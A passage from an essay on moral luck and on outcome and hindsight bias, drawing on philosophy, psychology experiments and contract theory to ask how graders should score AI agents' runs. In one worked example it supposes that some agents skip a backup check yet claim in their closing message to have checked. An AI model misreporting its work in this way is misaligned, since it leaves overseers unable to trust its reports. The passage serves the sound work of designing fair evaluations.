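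Moore objects that if the unlucky driver is right to blame himself more, we no longer have a good reason to deny that he is more blameworthy. Wolf can answer that no fixed amount of guilt goes with a given degree of fault, so two people may agree that they are equally blameworthy and still reasonably blame themselves to different degrees. Darren Domsky's objection is harder to meet. He argues that observers also judge the unlucky driver to be more blameworthy, and the nameless virtue doesn't explain their judgment.

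Wolf holds that an impartial observer should judge equally faulty actions to be equally blameworthy. A grader is meant to be an impartial observer, so on her view a grader should do the same.

### Lewis's penalty lottery

Criminal law often treats equally faulty actions differently. In Lewis's example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and equal effort. Dee hits and Dum misses. Dee is executed for murder, while Dum serves a short prison sentence for attempted murder. (Lewis invites readers who oppose the death penalty to substitute the highest penalty they accept.)

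Lewis argues that none of the usual purposes of punishment explains why the law punishes murder more harshly than attempted murder. Dee and Dum are equally wicked and equally dangerous. The law can't deter successful murders separately from attempts, because nobody who attempts murder makes a further choice about whether to succeed. A harsher penalty for success also seems unnecessary to discourage second attempts, since the law could punish two attempts more severely than one.

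He then suggests a better rationale. Suppose the punishment for attempted murder were a lottery that gave the criminal the same risk of death as he had imposed on the victim. Someone who created an 80% risk would draw from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw would mean death. Equally dangerous attempts would carry equal risks. Lewis changes this lottery into the existing practice in five steps:

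- An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret until sentencing.
- The official announces the result at once.
- Winners also serve a short prison term, so that a trial still matters when everyone knows the defendant has won.
- An exact re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies.
- The original crime serves as its own re-enactment, so the criminal loses if the actual victim dies.

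The last step produces the existing law. Lewis claims that none of the changes makes a significant difference to justice, so the existing practice is just if and only if the open lottery is. Dee and Dum received the same punishment, a risk of death with a short prison term for the winner, and Dee lost the lottery.

The arithmetic is easier to see with prison terms. If p is the risk to the victim, m the sentence for failure and s the sentence for success, the expected sentence is

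m + p(s − m)

If a failed murder attempt carried 5 years in prison and a successful one carried 25, an attempt with an 80% chance of killing would have an expected sentence of 21 years, and one with a 40% chance would have 13. Two people who take the same risk with someone's life would get the same expected sentence, and the court would never have to calculate the risk. Nor would it have to decide whether "risk" means the objective chance, the chance supported by the criminal's evidence or the chance he believed there was, because in each sense his risk of the longer sentence equals the victim's risk of death. Scoring agents by results is similarly attractive because nobody has to estimate the odds or choose whose information to use.

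Lewis is unsure whether the lottery is fair, so he stages an argument between "Yes" and "No". Yes points out that everyone faces the same odds, and that people accept lotteries as equal treatment when a benefit or burden can't be divided. No replies that some of the equally guilty die while others go free. Lewis thinks that Yes is winning the argument but that justice is somehow on No's side. He writes of the existing practice, "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

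Pomona College's teaching notes *Punishment lottery* develop No's complaint that people who are equally guilty and run equal risks still receive unequal punishments. In Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019), a student asks why the law shouldn't reverse the lottery and punish failed attempts more heavily, since everyone would still face the same odds. Lewis had noticed this possibility. Under a reversed lottery, the offender's risk of the heavier penalty equals the victim's risk of death only when that risk was exactly one half. Otherwise reversal favours the most dangerous attempts, because a shot with an 80% chance of killing would carry only a 20% chance of the heavier penalty. A harder objection for Lewis, from another student, is that he gives little reason to want a lottery even if one is permissible. A court that already knows how dangerous an attempt was could set the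 sentence directly. For at least some offences, the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states, prescribes the same punishment for attempts as for completed crimes.

The lottery therefore seems fair before the draw but not after it. It is defensible when the risk is impractical to measure, but hard to defend when the judge already knows it.

A grader who deducts 100 points for every data loss runs a similar lottery. The expected deduction is 20 points for an agent that skips the check and 2 for one that makes it, so the worse decision is penalised more on average. But Lewis's lottery is only for people whom a court has found guilty. This grader deducts points without first establishing fault, and so penalises an agent that did nothing wrong in 2% of runs with a check.

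### What applies to AI agents

Nagel distinguishes blaming a person from evaluating a thing as good or bad, and only blame seems unjustified when the person lacked control. A developer can therefore rate a badly trained AI agent below another, even though it did not choose its training, without claiming that it deserves blame.

Whether or not any of the agents has moral status, luck in results makes comparisons between them inaccurate, as in the backup case. This is a reason to score equal decisions alike.

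Choosing which agent to use again raises a similar problem. David Enoch gives the example of a basketball coach who must decide which player takes the last shot of a tied game. We can judge the coach's choice by the odds, whether or not the shot goes in. Enoch argues that people have reason to care about this judgment because it predicts future behaviour better than a single result does. In the backup case, whether the agent checked is a better guide to how it will handle its next migration than how the run turned out. Developers can also put the same agent in circumstances it happened not to meet and observe what it does, which Zimmerman has to imagine.

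Lewis's remark about deterrence also applies to agents. An agent doesn't separately choose whether the status report will be wrong, so a penalty can improve its behaviour only by changing whether it checks. A penalty for losses may still teach it to check, if training averages over enough runs.

Desert and guilt presuppose someone who can be responsible. The complaint that Dee suffers more than Dum for the same conduct assumes that both have lives that punishment can damage. A low score raises the same complaint only if the agent has interests that the score can harm. Agent-regret also requires someone who can regret what they did, and an apology in a transcript doesn't establish that the agent can. The people who deploy the agent can take responsibility in Wolf's sense. She extends this virtue to the head of an agency who accepts the blame for harm its practices have caused. A company whose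 agent lost a customer's records could likewise offer to pay for the loss, even though the agent had checked the backup and chosen well.

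## How far does knowing the outcome change people's verdicts?

The puzzle of moral luck rests on the assumption that people blame the unlucky driver more than the lucky one. Psychologists have tested this, usually by giving people a short story with one of two endings and asking them to rate what the character did.

Much of this work builds on Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments on hindsight, which Baron and Hershey summarise. Fischhoff gave people scenarios and asked how likely various outcomes were. He told some of them what had happened and asked what probability people who did not know the outcome would give it. Their answers were higher than the estimates uninformed people actually gave. Knowing the outcome also changed which details of the scenario people considered relevant. A reviewer looking for the step where a run went wrong could easily be misled in the same way.

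Fischhoff measured estimates of probability, not verdicts on decisions. Baron and Hershey tested whether the outcome changes people's verdicts even when everyone knows the odds.

### Rating the thinking by the result

In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their instructions were to evaluate the quality of the thinking. In one case, a 55-year-old man has to stop work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

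Every student rated both versions, which were placed far apart in the questionnaire. Across all matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9%, and rated the two equally in the rest.

Some students may have suspected that the physician knew something the story left out. The third experiment left little room for this suspicion because it used bets decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one bet, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's outcome affected their ratings even when he turned it down. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing, but 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

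Across all the bets, a better result raised the rating of a risky choice by about 10 points. In the second experiment, which used medical cases and the same scale, the difference was between 3.5 and 5 points. So the effect was no smaller for the bets, where the students could learn nothing new about the odds from the result.

In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey told 29 students that the physician had no more relevant information than they did, and that someone else performed the operation. They analysed ratings only from students who said that outcomes should not count. Decisions with good outcomes still scored 2.9 points higher on the 60-point scale. The students also expected physicians whose decisions had turned out well to be more competent in future, by 3.4 points out of 100. Many admitted afterwards that the outcome had influenced them, and others may have been influenced without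 noticing. In the first experiment, four students said that they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher on average.

In the fifth experiment, 111 students in a class on thinking and decision making each read about only one result. They imagined a fellow student twice choosing a deck of cards to draw from for both of them, with a red card paying each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the fellow student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, but not after a red card. A student who lost on the first draw and switched had therefore made a better decision than one who won and switched.

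The class was more willing to let a fellow student choose for them again after reading that the student had won than after reading that the student had lost. Of the 29 people who read that the student lost both times, 12 became less willing and 3 became more willing. Of the 29 who read that the student won both times, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing.

### A larger replication

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people and registered their main predictions in advance. Each person read about one outcome and had to answer four comprehension questions correctly before rating the decision. When the physician had decided, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had decided, the averages were 1.76 after a success and 0.90 after a failure.

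Psychologists often report such differences as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Aiyer and colleagues found a d of 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 1.10 means that someone who read about the success would give a higher rating than someone who read about the failure about 78% of the time. For the same two cases in the original experiment, Aiyer and colleagues calculate 0.53 and 0.21. The replication firmly supports the direction of the effect, but the sizes are hard to compare because each student in the original experiment rated both versions.

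Most of Baron and Hershey's students said that outcomes should not count, but only 44 people in the replication said so. The average answer in every group was above 4 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant that one should definitely take the outcome into account. Most of these people were therefore not breaking a rule they accepted when they let the outcome affect their ratings. A company that wants its reviewers to ignore results can't assume that they already agree they should, and agreement may not be enough. The 44 people who did agree still gave the decision an average of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure (d = 0.64).

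Neither experiment included people who rated the decision without learning how it turned out, so the results can't show whether success raises a verdict, failure lowers it, or both.

### One ending or two

In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery tested a version of Nagel's bath example. Anna leaves her two-year-old son beside the bath for five minutes while she answers the phone, and comes back to find him drowned. Beth does the same and finds her son still standing where she left him. Kneer and Machery had 196 people read about one mother each and another 95 read about both.

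| Question about the mother | Effect of outcome (d), one ending | Effect of outcome (d), both endings | Share rating both mothers alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How wrong was her action?** | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| **How blameworthy is she?** | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| **How permissible was it?** | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| **How much punishment does she deserve?** | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

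Most people who saw both endings blamed the mothers equally, and a small minority accounted for the remaining difference. Kneer and Machery got similar results with a toymaker who fails to test a new supplier's paint for lead. Of 320 people who read both endings, 83% blamed the lucky and unlucky toymakers equally, and 55% would punish them equally. Kneer and Machery conclude that most people do not share the intuition about blame that the philosophical puzzle depends on.

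People who see two stories side by side may simply want to look consistent. Many of Baron and Hershey's students said they had remembered an earlier answer and repeated it. Those students gave equal ratings in only 46% of pairs, perhaps because the matching cases were far enough apart to take some effort to compare.

Kneer and Machery have other evidence that equal blame is a considered view. They asked 121 people, who had read no story, about two people who do exactly the same thing in the same frame of mind, with only chance making one result worse. About three quarters agreed that the two were equally blameworthy. Yet most participants in the bypass replication thought that outcomes should count. They were asked about a medical decision, with no mention of luck, whereas Kneer and Machery asked about blame and named chance as the only difference. People's stated principles seem to depend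 a good deal on how the question is asked.

Kneer and Machery point out that everyday judgment usually resembles the one-ending design. Someone reviewing a single failed run is in the same position, because they have no matching successful run to compare it with.

### Judgments of probability and negligence

To find out why the ending changes people's verdicts when they read only one, Kneer and Machery gave each of 566 people one version of the bath story and asked about the risk. Those who read that the boy drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read that he was safe. They also agreed more strongly that the mother should have believed an accident was likely (5.7 against 5.2 on a seven-point scale), but they did not think that she had known or believed more about the danger.

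Kneer and Machery then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one variable's effect passes through another. In their results, a bad outcome led people to estimate a higher probability of harm, this made the person seem more negligent, and that made the action seem worse. In the toymaker study, once they accounted for probability and negligence, outcome had no significant effect on judgments of wrongness or blame, but it still had a direct effect on punishment.

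Knowing the outcome changes people's verdicts largely through hindsight bias. Hindsight bias can't explain the results for Baron and Hershey's roulette bets, where the odds were fixed and known, so people seem to be prone to outcome bias as well. Facts hidden at the time of the decision can change verdicts as easily as later chance events can. In one example, a toymaker decided not to test paint for lead, and whether the paint contained lead was already settled at that point.

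Mediation analysis is limited here because it relies on correlations between answers on the same questionnaire. People in the bath study rated the mother's action before they estimated the risk. They may have blamed her first and then raised their estimate to justify it, as Alicke and colleagues propose in their "culpable control" model. A more direct test is to fix the probability for participants and see whether the blame changes.

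### Three remedies

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), included such a test in a series of ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. Half of the experiments concern Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she spends the money for flood barriers on new kitchens for the workers. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. The other half concern John, who tests a newly repaired car by speeding through an intersection on a normally deserted highway. He either meets nobody or injures another driver.

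They tried three ways of reducing the effect of the outcome. In the first, people estimated the probability of harm before and after learning the outcome. In the second, people read both possible outcomes before learning which had occurred. In the third, people read an expert witness's estimate of the chance of harm, which was 5% for the flood.

| Remedy | Flood: blame (d) | Flood: punishment (d) | Intersection: blame (d) | Intersection: punishment (d) |
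|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| **Estimate the probability first** | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| **Consider the other ending** | 0.48 | 0.44 | Not significant | 0.91 |
| **Expert states the probability** | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

(The flood experiment on considering the other ending had its own comparison group, with effects of 0.94 on blame and 1.22 on punishment.)

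In the pooled data from both stories, estimating the probability first did not significantly reduce the effect of the outcome on judgments of blame or negligence. The two groups gave similar estimates before they learned the outcome, but having made an estimate did not stop people from changing their minds afterwards.

Considering the other ending and hearing the expert each significantly reduced the outcome's effects on negligence, blame and punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń rate the expert's testimony as the best remedy. With it, judged probability and negligence no longer differed significantly between the endings, although more than half of the people in the flood experiment still put the objective probability above the expert's 5%. But in both stories, considering the other ending reduced the effect on punishment more than the testimony did.

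The expert's testimony is also the more direct test of whether knowing the outcome changes blame by changing people's estimates of the risk. When Kneer and Skoczeń used it to fix the probability, the difference in blame shrank, which is hard to explain if people only adjust their estimates to suit a verdict they have already reached. A small effect on blame remained even though people judged the risk to be about the same, much as in Baron and Hershey's experiments.

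A reviewer of the backup case could take the odds from the documentation instead of an expert, but for most real runs someone would have to estimate them. Kneer and Skoczeń warn courts to choose experts carefully, because an expert's estimate of the odds strongly influences verdicts. An estimate that was much too high could make a sensible decision look careless, whatever its outcome.

### Why punishment differs from blame

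The outcome affected punishment more than blame in all of these stories. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) examined this difference in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, using a story about a man named Peter Garmess. Garmess comes home early, hears noises upstairs, opens his daughter's bedroom door and kills the man inside with a gun or a baseball bat. The man is either a burglar or his daughter's boyfriend, whom Garmess has never met and who has come to collect some of her things.

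In their first experiment, with 300 people, participants recommended a punishment 2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 when Garmess killed the boyfriend. They also judged Garmess more negligent when the victim was innocent, which accounted for nearly all of the difference. The remaining 0.3 points were not statistically significant.

Both endings in that experiment involve a death. In the second experiment, with 241 people, Nobes and colleagues let the burglar escape unharmed. This time the outcome also had a strong direct effect on punishment. Most people punished Garmess severely only if the boyfriend had died and they thought Garmess had been negligent. If the burglar got away, they assigned little or no punishment, almost regardless of how negligent they thought Garmess was. Blame still depended mainly on negligence.

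The second experiment also included a version in which Garmess carries no weapon and only calls out. The startled man, who is either the boyfriend or the burglar, falls down the stairs. The boyfriend dies, while the burglar runs off unhurt. People rated Garmess's negligence at 1.3 out of 10, compared with 5.1 when he used the bat and 7.0 when he used the gun. In this version, the outcome had no significant effect on punishment, blame or wrongness.

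This result is somewhat reassuring about an agent that was plainly careful but unlucky. Baron and Hershey, by contrast, set the death rate in the bypass case at 8% to make the decision look difficult. Outcomes may matter most when a reviewer is unsure whether the decision was reasonable, though no experiment here directly varied that uncertainty.

Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that punishment depends on outcomes because it has practical purposes, such as deterrence, that go beyond moral assessment. Whatever the reason, reviewers will probably give more weight to the result if they are asked how large a penalty an agent should receive than if they are asked how well it chose, so the wording of a review form matters.

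### Judging a robot

All the decision-makers so far have been human. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people a story about "Jarvis", who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Many people nearby fall seriously ill if the season is dry, but if it is rainy, the fertiliser is too diluted to hurt anyone.

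Whether Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on blame for the robot, the employee and the firm alike. When Jarvis did not know, people blamed the employee and the firm more if harm occurred, but blamed the robot less, which Stuart and Kneer call an inverse outcome effect. When harm occurred, people also blamed the robot less than the employee or the firm, whether or not Jarvis knew.

The evidence for the reversal in people's ratings of the robot is weak. The effect just reached statistical significance when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and did not reach it when the robot was ignorant (p = 0.078). The study used one story, with about 43 people reading each of its 12 versions. There is stronger evidence that people blamed the robot less than the others after harm.

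Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that people look for a human who is really responsible after serious harm, but blame the robot freely when little is at stake. They warn that an AI system trained on such feedback might learn to prefer riskier actions. If they are right about the cause, a low blame rating could mean that a reviewer holds the developer responsible, not that the agent chose well. This is a reason to ask reviewers separately how good the decision was and who should answer for the damage.

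### Expert reviewers and long transcripts

The people in these experiments were mainly students and members of the public who read a story of a few sentences. Reviewers of agent runs may be engineers or security specialists and may have to read hundreds of steps.

The evidence on professionals is thinner. Baron and Hershey describe a 1981 study by Mitchell and Kalb in which nurses read about a colleague's poor nursing, such as leaving a bed railing down. When the patient fell out of bed, the nurses judged the accident more probable and the colleague more responsible than when nothing happened. The nurses were not necessarily biased, because a fall might reasonably suggest that the patient had been restless, which the colleague could have noticed. Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias and that reminders of professional identity strengthen it. Kneer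 and Skoczeń cite studies in which the severity of an outcome affected how legal experts in France and Germany judged intention and knowledge, along with one that gives reason for doubt. Expertise may reduce the effect, but it would be unwise to rely on expertise to remove it.

A long transcript could weaken or strengthen the effect compared with the short stories. It contains more direct evidence about what the agent knew and did, so a careful reader has less need to infer carelessness from the result. It also contains many more details that may look like warnings once the reader knows something went wrong. The short stories identify the decision and often supply the odds, but a reviewer with a transcript usually has to work out both, and knowing the ending could distort both judgments.

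Someone who reviews many runs of the same task may see both good and bad results, somewhat like participants in studies that show each person both endings. But real runs seldom differ only by luck, and the reviewer may not recognise the same decision in two widely separated transcripts. The students Baron and Hershey tested rated nearly identical cases in one sitting, and the outcome still changed their ratings in more than half of the pairs.

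## When is the outcome good evidence about the decision?

The students who judged Baron and Hershey's roulette bets already knew the odds, so the result gave them no further evidence about the gambler's choice. Graders of agent runs rarely know as much. Part of the transcript may be missing, or they may not know how reliable the backup service is. In those cases, a lost database table can be some evidence about the agent's decision.

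An outcome can't make a decision good or bad, but it can help a grader find out which it was. Some psychologists would still forbid graders to use it. According to *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World*, an evaluator should consider only the information that the decision-maker had or failed to obtain, and how they processed it, and must ignore the outcome because it comes after the decision. This is a reasonable standard for a good decision, but it doesn't follow that the evaluator must ignore the outcome. Something that comes after a decision can still be evidence about it, just as a footprint is evidence of the step that made it.

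Baron and Hershey use the term "Actor Information" for what only the decision-maker knew, and they regard the outcome as a fair clue to it. They think a judge who knows only that a space shuttle has crashed can reasonably start by supposing that someone decided badly. The outcome is most useful when the decision-maker knew much more than the judge, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive the judge about that knowledge.

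### Reasoning back from a data loss

Suppose agents check the backup's status in 80% of runs and the grader sees only whether the data survived. With the odds from the backup case, 1,000 runs would on average divide as follows.

| | Data survive | Data lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent checked** | 784 | 16 | 800 |
| **Agent skipped the check** | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| **All runs** | 944 | 56 | 1,000 |

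Bayes' rule gives the chance that the agent checked, given a loss:

P(check | loss) = (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20) ≈ 0.29

In the table, the agent had checked in 16 of the 56 losses, so a loss lowers the chance that it checked from 80% to about 29%. A success raises that chance only to about 83%, because the agent had checked in 784 of the 944 successes.

A loss is much stronger evidence than a success because a loss is ten times as likely without the check as with it, while a success is only about 1.2 times as likely with the check as without it. If each agent either always checked or never did, a grader would need to see 11 or 12 successful runs to offset one loss.

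The conclusion also depends on how common the check is. If agents checked in 99% of runs, a loss would raise the chance that the agent had skipped the check from 1% to about 9%. The grader should become more suspicious, but the agent probably still checked.

Psychologists have argued over this kind of inference. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised research that had not shown that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring P from "if P, then Q" and Q. Applied to decisions, the fallacy would be to reason that because bad decisions tend to cause losses and there was a loss, the decision was probably bad. That conclusion happens to be true if 80% of agents check, and it is false if 99% do. But in both cases the loss makes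 a bad decision more likely than it was before, so the outcome is evidence about the decision.

### What the transcript already settles

If the transcript contains the agent's call to the backup service and the service's reply, the loss is no further evidence of whether the agent checked. If the grader also knows the odds the agent had read, the loss is no further evidence of the decision's quality either.

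When the record is less complete, a data loss can be evidence about whether the agent checked. Suppose the grader has only the agent's closing message, which claims that it checked. Every agent that checked makes this claim, but so do half of those that skipped the check. Out of 1,000 runs, 900 would end with the claim, and it would be true in 800 of them (89%). Of those 900 runs, 36 would lose data, and the claim would be true in only 16 of the 36 (44%). A loss would therefore give the grader good reason to ask for the tool logs.

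The general rule is that an outcome bears on a decision only through what the record leaves unknown. Let D be the fact about the decision that the grader wants to establish, R everything the grader knows apart from the result, and Y the result. The result is irrelevant to D when

P(D | R, Y) = P(D | R)

The outcome adds no evidence about the decision when the record of the run already shows how good the decision was. Otherwise, the outcome may help if, given that record, its probability still depends on how good the decision was. The record may leave unclear what the agent did, what it had seen or how large the risks were.

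*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, proposes that courts treat outcomes as a category of evidence and offers a framework for deciding how much weight they deserve. It also considers when a jury should hear about outcomes under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. A similar test would keep the outcome of a run from a grader who has the full transcript and documented odds, because the outcome would prove nothing about the decision and could still distort the grade. A grader who has only the agent's closing message should probably see the outcome.

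### Hedden's defence of hindsight

A grader who has seen everything the agent saw may still be unsure how much risk that evidence pointed to. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that, for this reason, much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is rational.

He defines hindsight bias as being more confident that some evidence supports a hypothesis when one knows that the hypothesis is true. Let H be the hypothesis and S the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the agent's evidence supports it. In one version of the definition, a person shows hindsight bias if

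E[S | H] > E[S]

so that learning H raises their average estimate of S. Hedden gives two independent reasons why it often should.

One is that the truth of H is evidence about what the agent had seen. Jurors deciding whether a railway company should have expected a derailment may read extensive expert testimony, but a long-serving employee has seen things that the testimony doesn't cover. Evidence is more likely to point towards the truth than away from it, so if a train did derail, that makes it more likely that the employee had seen signs of danger.

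The other reason applies even if the grader has all the agent's evidence. Hedden imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. The analyst thinks each version is equally likely to be right. If an exposed person then turns out to have the cancer, the analyst's confidence in the 0.999 version should rise from 50% to 99.9%, by Bayes' rule. The outcome has helped the analyst interpret the same data.

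Hedden supports this with a point about probability. If A makes B more likely, B also makes A more likely. Most philosophers who discuss the question think that people who learn their evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than they had realised should often become more confident in the hypothesis. If so, learning that the hypothesis is true should make them more confident that their evidence supported it strongly.

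Hedden argues that even a perfectly rational person can have reason to doubt her own view of what the evidence supports. In an example Hedden takes from David Christensen, a perfect reasoner proves a theorem and then hears that her coffee contained a drug that causes 99% of people to make subtle logical mistakes without noticing. She should doubt her proof, even though it is sound. Human graders are not perfect reasoners anyway, and Hedden thinks hindsight is an appropriate response to that.

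### How large a shift is reasonable?

Hedden concedes that people may shift too far, or shift for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. The size of a reasonable shift can be worked out if the grader trusts the evidence, in the sense that events to which it gives a probability of p happen with frequency p. Suppose the grader is unsure of p, and the grader's estimates have a mean of m and a variance of v. Once the event has happened, each candidate value of p gains weight in proportion to p itself, so the new mean is

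E[p²] / E[p] = m + v/m

A grader who knows p exactly has zero variance and should not change their estimate after seeing the outcome. But suppose the grader has lost the documentation and thinks the agent's evidence put the risk of loss after a check at either 2% or 10%, with equal confidence. The mean is 6%, and a loss should raise it to about 8.7%. The loss does not justify concluding that the agent faced a 25% risk.

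The same reasoning makes some of the experiments harder to interpret. In Kneer and Machery's bath study, people's estimates of the risk differed by 12 points between the two endings. If people's beliefs about the probability have mean m and variance v, the bad ending should raise the mean by v/m and the safe ending should lower it by v/(1 − m), so the reasonable gap between the two groups is v/m + v/(1 − m). A gap of 12 points would be reasonable for people whose uncertainty about the probability had a standard deviation of about 17 points, and few people could estimate the risk of leaving a toddler beside a bath much more precisely than that.

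Kneer and Skoczeń tried to test whether such shifts are mistakes by showing people both endings of the flood story. About 80% gave the two farmers probabilities within five points of each other, which Kneer and Skoczeń take as evidence that the larger gap between people who read only one ending is an error. This counts against the idea that "probability" means something different after a disaster, but not against Hedden's view. People who see both endings have the same two results to learn from when they judge each farmer, so they should give both the same probability.

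Nobes and colleagues also prefer a rational explanation for their story of the man who shoots an intruder. Readers who learn that the intruder was a harmless visitor realise that they had overlooked this possibility and that the shooter should have considered it. Readers who learn that he was a burglar may never think of it. Each group responds sensibly to what it has read, but the lucky shooter still gets a better verdict for the same carelessness. A grader can avoid this by asking what could have gone wrong in successful runs too.

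### Replies to Hedden

The blog post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* makes a similar case about people's memories of their own opinions. It argues that people who trust their judgement but are unsure what they thought should conclude after an event that they had half expected it. A commenter objects that the probability someone assigned earlier is fixed, so using later information to state it is far from rational. But people can learn about fixed quantities from later evidence, as a doctor does when estimating how long ago a bone broke. The objection is stronger when a record exists. If the agent wrote "risk of loss about 2%" in its transcript before it deleted the table, the grader should use that figure rather than infer it from the loss.

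A more serious difficulty for graders is that agents act on their evidence. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico 2003) divides the use of outcomes to judge other people into two inferences, first from the outcome to one's own estimate, then from one's own estimate to the other person's. The second inference can fail or even run in the opposite direction. Among agents that checked the backup, the evidence gives an average chance of 20% that the backup is incomplete, before anyone reads the reports. That chance becomes 100% if the report reads "failed" and about 2.4% if it reads "complete". But the agents that read "failed" make a fresh backup and lose nothing, so every loss comes from an agent that read "complete". A grader who learns of a loss should therefore lower their estimate of the risk indicated by the agent's evidence, from 20% to about 2.4%.

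Hedden allows for exceptions, such as an evil demon who plants misleading evidence. An agent that heeds warnings can also create an exception. The more reliably it heeds them, the larger the share of its failures that will come from cases where it had no warning. If the grader doesn't know whether the agent heeds warnings, a failure may mean either that it ignored a warning or that it never received one, and the grader can tell which only by reading the transcript.

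Hedden also suggests that attempts to remove hindsight bias, such as keeping the outcome from jurors, may be misguided. In *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024), Mikkel Gerken disputes Hedden's account of the psychology. Gerken restates Hedden's main insights as two principles and argues that psychologists often recognise them already, use them in their explanations and design studies around them. He concludes that there is ample evidence for both outcome bias and hindsight bias.

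Baron and Hershey's work supports Gerken. They described the legitimate use of outcomes more than a decade before Hedden's critique, and they designed their experiments to exclude it. Hedden's argument can't explain why ratings of roulette bets still followed the result, or why a small effect on blame remained in Kneer and Skoczeń's flood story after the expert's testimony. Gerken seems right about outcome bias, but Hedden's argument is more persuasive about hindsight bias, at least where people had to guess the odds for themselves.

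### Holmström's informativeness principle

Economists have a similar rule for deciding when pay should depend on results. Bengt Holmström's 1979 article *Moral Hazard and Observability* considers an employer who can't see a worker's effort, only results that depend on both effort and luck. Linking pay to results gives the worker a reason to work hard, but it also exposes the worker to luck, and someone who dislikes risk will want higher average pay in return. Under the informativeness principle, pay should depend on a result exactly when it adds information about effort beyond what the employer already observes.

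In the simplest version, the worker either makes the effort or doesn't, and the best contract satisfies

1/u′(w) = λ + μ(1 − P(observations | no effort) / P(observations | effort))

Here w is the worker's pay, u′(w) is the value to the worker of one more dollar at that pay, and λ and μ are positive constants. A risk-averse worker values an extra dollar less the more they already earn, so pay rises with the expression in brackets.

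Suppose a company hires a contractor to move the customer table and wants to encourage the status check. If the company sees only the result, the expression is 1 − 0.20/0.02 = −9 after a loss and 1 − 0.80/0.98 ≈ 0.18 if the data survive. The best contract therefore has a large penalty for losses and a small bonus for success. If the company also has a log that the contractor could have produced only by running the check, the expression equals 1 whether or not the data survive. Pay should then depend on the log alone, because a penalty for losses would add risk without adding incentive.

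But the principle is about incentives, not blame. If the contract works, every contractor checks the backup, and the company knows they do. Without the log, the company must still penalise contractors who lose data, or the incentive to check would disappear. So a result can belong in a pay formula even when nobody believes the person who loses pay did anything wrong.

### What the grade is for

A grader assigning blame should use the outcome only to fill gaps in the record of what the agent knew and did. Another reason to punish worse results more severely, mentioned by Baron and Hershey, is that a simple rule may set a clearer precedent for others. This reason also concerns incentives, and it doesn't show that the unlucky agent chose worse.

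Someone choosing which agent to use again is predicting how each will perform, and past results can reveal weaknesses that no grader has noticed. Suppose an agent checks the status in each of 100 migrations and loses data in 10 of them. The documented odds imply about two losses, and ten or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such series. Either the odds are wrong or the agent is making a mistake that is hard to see in its transcripts. A single loss in 100 migrations would not suggest either problem.

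Results are also a quick way to choose which transcripts to read. In the 1,000 runs above, a reviewer who read the 56 that lost data would find a skipped check in 71% of them, compared with 20% of a random sample. The reviewer would still miss 160 of the 200 skipped checks, so reading the failed runs can't replace reading some successful ones.

For training, a reward doesn't have to identify the cause of each loss, since its errors may average out over enough runs. An AI agent has no income to protect from risk, but a result that adds no information still adds noise to its score. Under Holmström's principle, developers would therefore reward the recorded check and ignore the loss, provided the check is all that matters. They can rarely be sure that it is, because the result may reflect other aspects of the agent's work that they didn't think to record.

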